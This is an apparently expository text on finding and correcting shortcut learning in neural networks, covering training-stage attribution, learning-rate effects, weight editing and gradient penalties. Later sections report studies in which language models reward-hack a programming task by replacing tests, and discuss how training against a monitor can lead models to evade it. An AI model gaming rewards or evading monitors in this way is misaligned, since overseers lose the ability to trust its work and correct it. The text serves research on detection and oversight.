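Here $\theta_K$ stands for the final parameters and $\theta_K^{-S}$ for the parameters the run would have reached without the stage. The function $\gamma$ measures performance, for example by the log-likelihood of a label. To avoid retraining for every stage, the method estimates how later updates amplified or shrank the change that each update made. It then uses the gradient of $\gamma$ to convert the result into a change in performance.

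In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset, where hair colour correlates with gender. They divided the run into ten stages and scored each by its effect on how well the network's output matched the person's gender. Retraining without the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, a drop of about 11% in probability. Retraining without the lowest-scoring stage raised the log-likelihood by 0.086. The pattern was the same for a language model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments in the CivilComments dataset, where the confounding feature was the mention of a demographic group. Skipping the top three stages lowered the likelihood of that feature, and skipping the two stages with negative scores raised it.

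The scores evidently identify influential stages, but skipping those stages may not produce a better classifier. Because hair colour and gender are correlated, the predictions of a network that became worse at recognising hair colour would also match gender less closely. Measuring accuracy on exceptions such as blond men would help show whether the network relies less on gender or has only become worse at recognising hair colour.

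The estimates are also less reliable for early stages, because the possible error grows exponentially with the number of steps that follow. In another experiment on the faces, which had three stages, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.55 for the first stage and 0.84 for the last. This is a serious limitation because networks tend to learn easy cues early. The method also helps little when every batch contains the same share of tagged X-rays, because no stage is then more responsible than another. Zhang and colleagues recommend it for diagnosis, not as an automatic remedy.

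### Changing the learning rate, the stopping point or the architecture

In fine-tuning, a lower learning rate preserves more of the original model. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter language models at a range of learning rates, then compared checkpoints with the same training loss. Checkpoints from runs with higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their activations had rotated further from the original model's.

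They explain this by examining individual training steps. As a step gets longer, the activations rotate roughly in proportion, but each increase in length reduces the loss by a smaller amount. Suppose a short step lowers the loss by 1 unit and rotates the activations by 1 degree, while a step twice as long lowers the loss by 1.6 units and rotates them by 2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 8 units then takes eight short steps and 8 degrees of rotation, or five long steps and 10 degrees. The differences between learning rates emerged early in fine-tuning, so reducing the rate after a late warning would probably achieve little.

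For networks trained from scratch, the best change may instead be to raise the learning rate. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports that high rates make networks less dependent on spurious features. This need not conflict with the fine-tuning result, which concerns forgetting, not shortcuts. Rofin and colleagues argue that high rates favour new features over pretrained ones, and a network trained from scratch has no pretrained features to lose.

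Whether to stop early depends on when the fault appears. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, emergent misalignment came late, after the models had acquired most of the coding skill, so stopping before it appeared would have sacrificed little of that skill. When a spurious cue is easy to learn, stopping at the first warning can be a mistake, because the core feature may overtake the cue later, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified model. The engineer should therefore measure reliance on the cue at several checkpoints. Going back to an earlier checkpoint makes sense if reliance is rising, and continuing makes sense if it is falling.

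A different architecture can make a cue harder to learn, as with the Deep Set that could not register the position of a patch. A small change can be enough. Chew and Wang removed most of the reliance on the cue by changing how the network combines information from different positions and retraining its final part. A larger change usually means training again from the start, and a new architecture may make some other cue easy to learn. Changing the architecture is most worthwhile when the same cue keeps returning across runs.

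### Correcting the network directly

An engineer can also alter the trained network instead of the training. Vitry and colleagues' method, which uses a classifier's mistakes to find suspicious concepts, can also suppress those concepts. It subtracts them from the activations of each new image and rescales the result to the original length. On images of birds, this worked much better than suppressing random concepts. On photographs of faces, it raised accuracy in the worst group from 43.4% to 53.8% and lowered overall accuracy only from 95.3% to 94.9%. But suppressing random concepts gave a worst-group accuracy of 45.4% with an uncertainty of 17.9 points, so the evidence for faces is much weaker. The correction doesn't change the weights, and if training resumes on the same data, relying on the spurious cue will still reduce the loss.

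Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, do change the weights. They treat a layer as a table that converts an input pattern $k$ into an output $Wk$, where $W$ is the layer's weight matrix. They take an image with the cue and a cleaned copy of the same image, and edit $W$ so that the first produces nearly the same output as the second:

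$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$$

The vector $k^*$ is the pattern from the image with the cue, and the method solves for the vector $\Lambda$. The matrix $C$ summarises the patterns the layer normally receives, and using its inverse limits the edit's effect on other patterns. The method computes integrated gradients along the path from the image with the cue to the cleaned copy, and selects the layer where an edit should reduce the difference in output most.

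One test used skin images in which some benign lesions had coloured patches beside them. In the cleaned copies, skin from elsewhere in the same image covered the patches.

| Network | Overall accuracy (%) | Images without patches (%) | Images with patches (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 79.0 | 61.5 | 87.5 |
| Fine-tuned on 20 cleaned images | 80.5 | 53.0 | 64.5 |
| Edited using 10 cleaned images | 80.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 |

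The edit reduced the accuracy gap between images with and without patches from 26 points to 1.5, entirely by lowering accuracy on images with patches. Accuracy on images without patches stayed at about 61%. The edit therefore removed the shortcut without making the network better at recognising lesions, and a hospital that needs a better classifier would still have to train one.

### Penalising flagged answers or leaving them out

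In reinforcement learning, the engineer can respond to flags while training continues. Wong and colleagues compared two responses to the programming loophole. One was a penalty that lowers the reward of each flagged answer by the amount a correct solution earns. The other was screening, which leaves flagged answers out of the update.

With a perfect monitor, the final models exploited the loophole in about 0% of answers after penalties and 0.9% after screening. The 0.9% probably comes from answers that solved the problem but also replaced the tests. The monitor didn't classify these as hacks, so they kept their full reward, and training reinforced replacing the tests.

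Penalties can fail when the monitor misses some hacks. In this experiment a correct solution earned 3 points and a properly formatted answer earned 0.5. If a monitor catches 90% of hacks and the penalty is 3 points, the average reward for a hack is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8.$$

An honest but wrong answer scores only 0.5, so when the model can't solve a problem, hacking still scores higher on average. The penalty has to exceed $3/0.9 = 3.33$ points to make hacking worse than failing. A larger penalty also takes more points from honest answers that the monitor flags by mistake.

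Screening has a different weakness. If a poor monitor removes most of the answers, the few hacks it misses make up a large part of what remains. In one run, the monitor was removing more than half of the answers when hacking took over. Across monitors at all accuracy levels, including perfect ones with some labels deliberately flipped, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. However, at the same monitor accuracy, screening harmed the models' programming less than the penalty did, by 2.3 percentage points.

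A monitor's overall accuracy poorly predicted how well it prevented hacking. Penalties based on a probe with about 80% accuracy kept hacking at 0%, while penalties based on a monitor with 90% accuracy allowed 15% on average. Wong and colleagues suggest that the probe may detect precursors of hacking. Another possible explanation is that the probe's errors were mostly false alarms, while the 90% monitor missed a tenth of the hacks because it was a perfect monitor with a tenth of its labels flipped. The judge's results support this second explanation. The judge was only about 50% accurate during training but caught 85% to 95% of hacks, and penalties based on it still gave some protection, although the models learned less about programming.

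### Penalising the explanation itself

With a known cue in a classifier, the engineer can add a penalty on its attribution to the loss. Ross and colleagues introduced a widely used version:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \Big( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \Big)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, and the last keeps the parameters small. In the middle term, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for example $n$. A person sets $A_{nd}$ to 1 if input $d$ of example $n$ should not matter and to 0 otherwise. This middle term is large when small changes to the irrelevant inputs would change the prediction. For the X-rays, $A$ would mark the pixels of the tag.

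They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. A network trained without the penalty scored 55% on the test, compared with 96% for one trained and tested on digits without squares. Penalising the gradients on the squares raised accuracy to about 96%.

The penalty's strength, $\lambda_1$, is a hyperparameter, and the validation set is unreliable for tuning it if that set contains the same cue. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the cross-entropy term and the attribution penalty roughly equal in size.

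They also suggest a procedure for when nobody knows which inputs to mark. After training one network, the engineer marks the inputs where its gradients were largest, trains a second network with a penalty on its gradients there, and repeats. This produces a series of networks that reach similar accuracy for different reasons, and an expert chooses between them. On the digits, the second network had already stopped using the squares. For X-rays, this would give a radiologist a handful of networks to compare instead of thousands of heatmaps.

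Later work found that penalising gradients can fail because a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. A network can have no gradient at the square's actual shade and still change its answer when the shade changes a lot. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* therefore penalises the largest gradient anywhere within a range of changes to the marked inputs. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so the paper approximates it in three ways, one of which computes an upper bound. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the upper-bound version.

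| Training | Digits with squares (%) | Skin lesions (%) | Plants (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 22.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Penalty on the gradient | 85.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Penalty on the bound | 94.7 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

On the skin lesions, the simple penalty also lowered average accuracy across groups from 82.0% to 72.5%, while the stronger one raised it to 85.4%. The paper reports that marking the irrelevant inputs in 20% of the training examples can be enough. All of these methods except the series of networks still require someone to know where the cue is.

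### When the monitor becomes a target

After a network has been trained with a gradient penalty, a dark corner in its heatmap is no longer good evidence that it does not use the tag. The penalty falls if the network stops using the tag, but it also falls if the network's output merely becomes flat around the tags in the training images.

The same objection applies to any monitor that influences training. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, illustrates it with a simple calculation. Suppose that 10% of training methods produce a sound model, and that a test passes 90% of sound models and 10% of faulty ones. If the engineer trains models by randomly chosen methods and discards each one that fails, the odds that an accepted model is sound are

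$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.90 \times 0.10} = 1,$$

or 50%. On average this takes between five and six attempts. If the engineer instead adds the test result to the loss, and a slight change is enough for a faulty model to pass, training will probably make that slight change. The model passes, but the chance that it is sound stays near 10%.

Making changes until the monitor gives no more warnings falls between these two cases. The calculation for discarded models assumes that each attempt is a fresh draw. An engineer who repeatedly adjusts the same run and keeps the changes that reduce warnings is using the monitor's output to guide the search, though much more weakly than gradient descent does. Even with fresh draws, every faulty model that passes has a fault the test missed, so running the same test again adds nothing. Selection also can't compensate for a weak test. If 1% of models are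 sound and they are only twice as likely to pass as faulty ones, about 2% of the accepted models are sound.

The programming experiment gives some evidence that models learn to evade monitors. In the runs where hacking took over, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points from the start to the end of training. In one of these runs, the answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was least accurate on long answers. There were too few such runs to establish that evasion caused the decline. Penalties based on the probe still prevented hacking in all three runs, so training against a monitor does not always make it ineffective.

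Using one monitor in training doesn't spoil the others if they fail in different ways. A reply on the same forum, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are better used in training and others held in reserve, because what engineers don't train on determines what they can still measure. In the example above, a second test with the same error rates and independent errors would raise the chance that an accepted model is sound from 50% to 90%. If the second test makes errors on exactly the same models as the first, the chance stays at 50%.

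Engineers can check whether monitors fail independently. They could plant a known fault, train against one monitor, and measure how many of the remaining faults the other monitors still catch. A probe and a heatmap computed from the same layer might well fail together. Tests of behaviour are more likely to remain independent because they don't depend on how the network represents the cue. Wong and colleagues judged their final models by behaviour, running the real tests and using names for the grader's function that mostly differed from the one in training.

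For the X-ray classifier, the engineer could use heatmaps to guide changes during training and swap tags between images to check whether each change worked. But this kind of behavioural test also loses value if the engineer keeps making changes until the network passes it. The engineer should therefore save images from a third hospital for a final test once the changes are finished.
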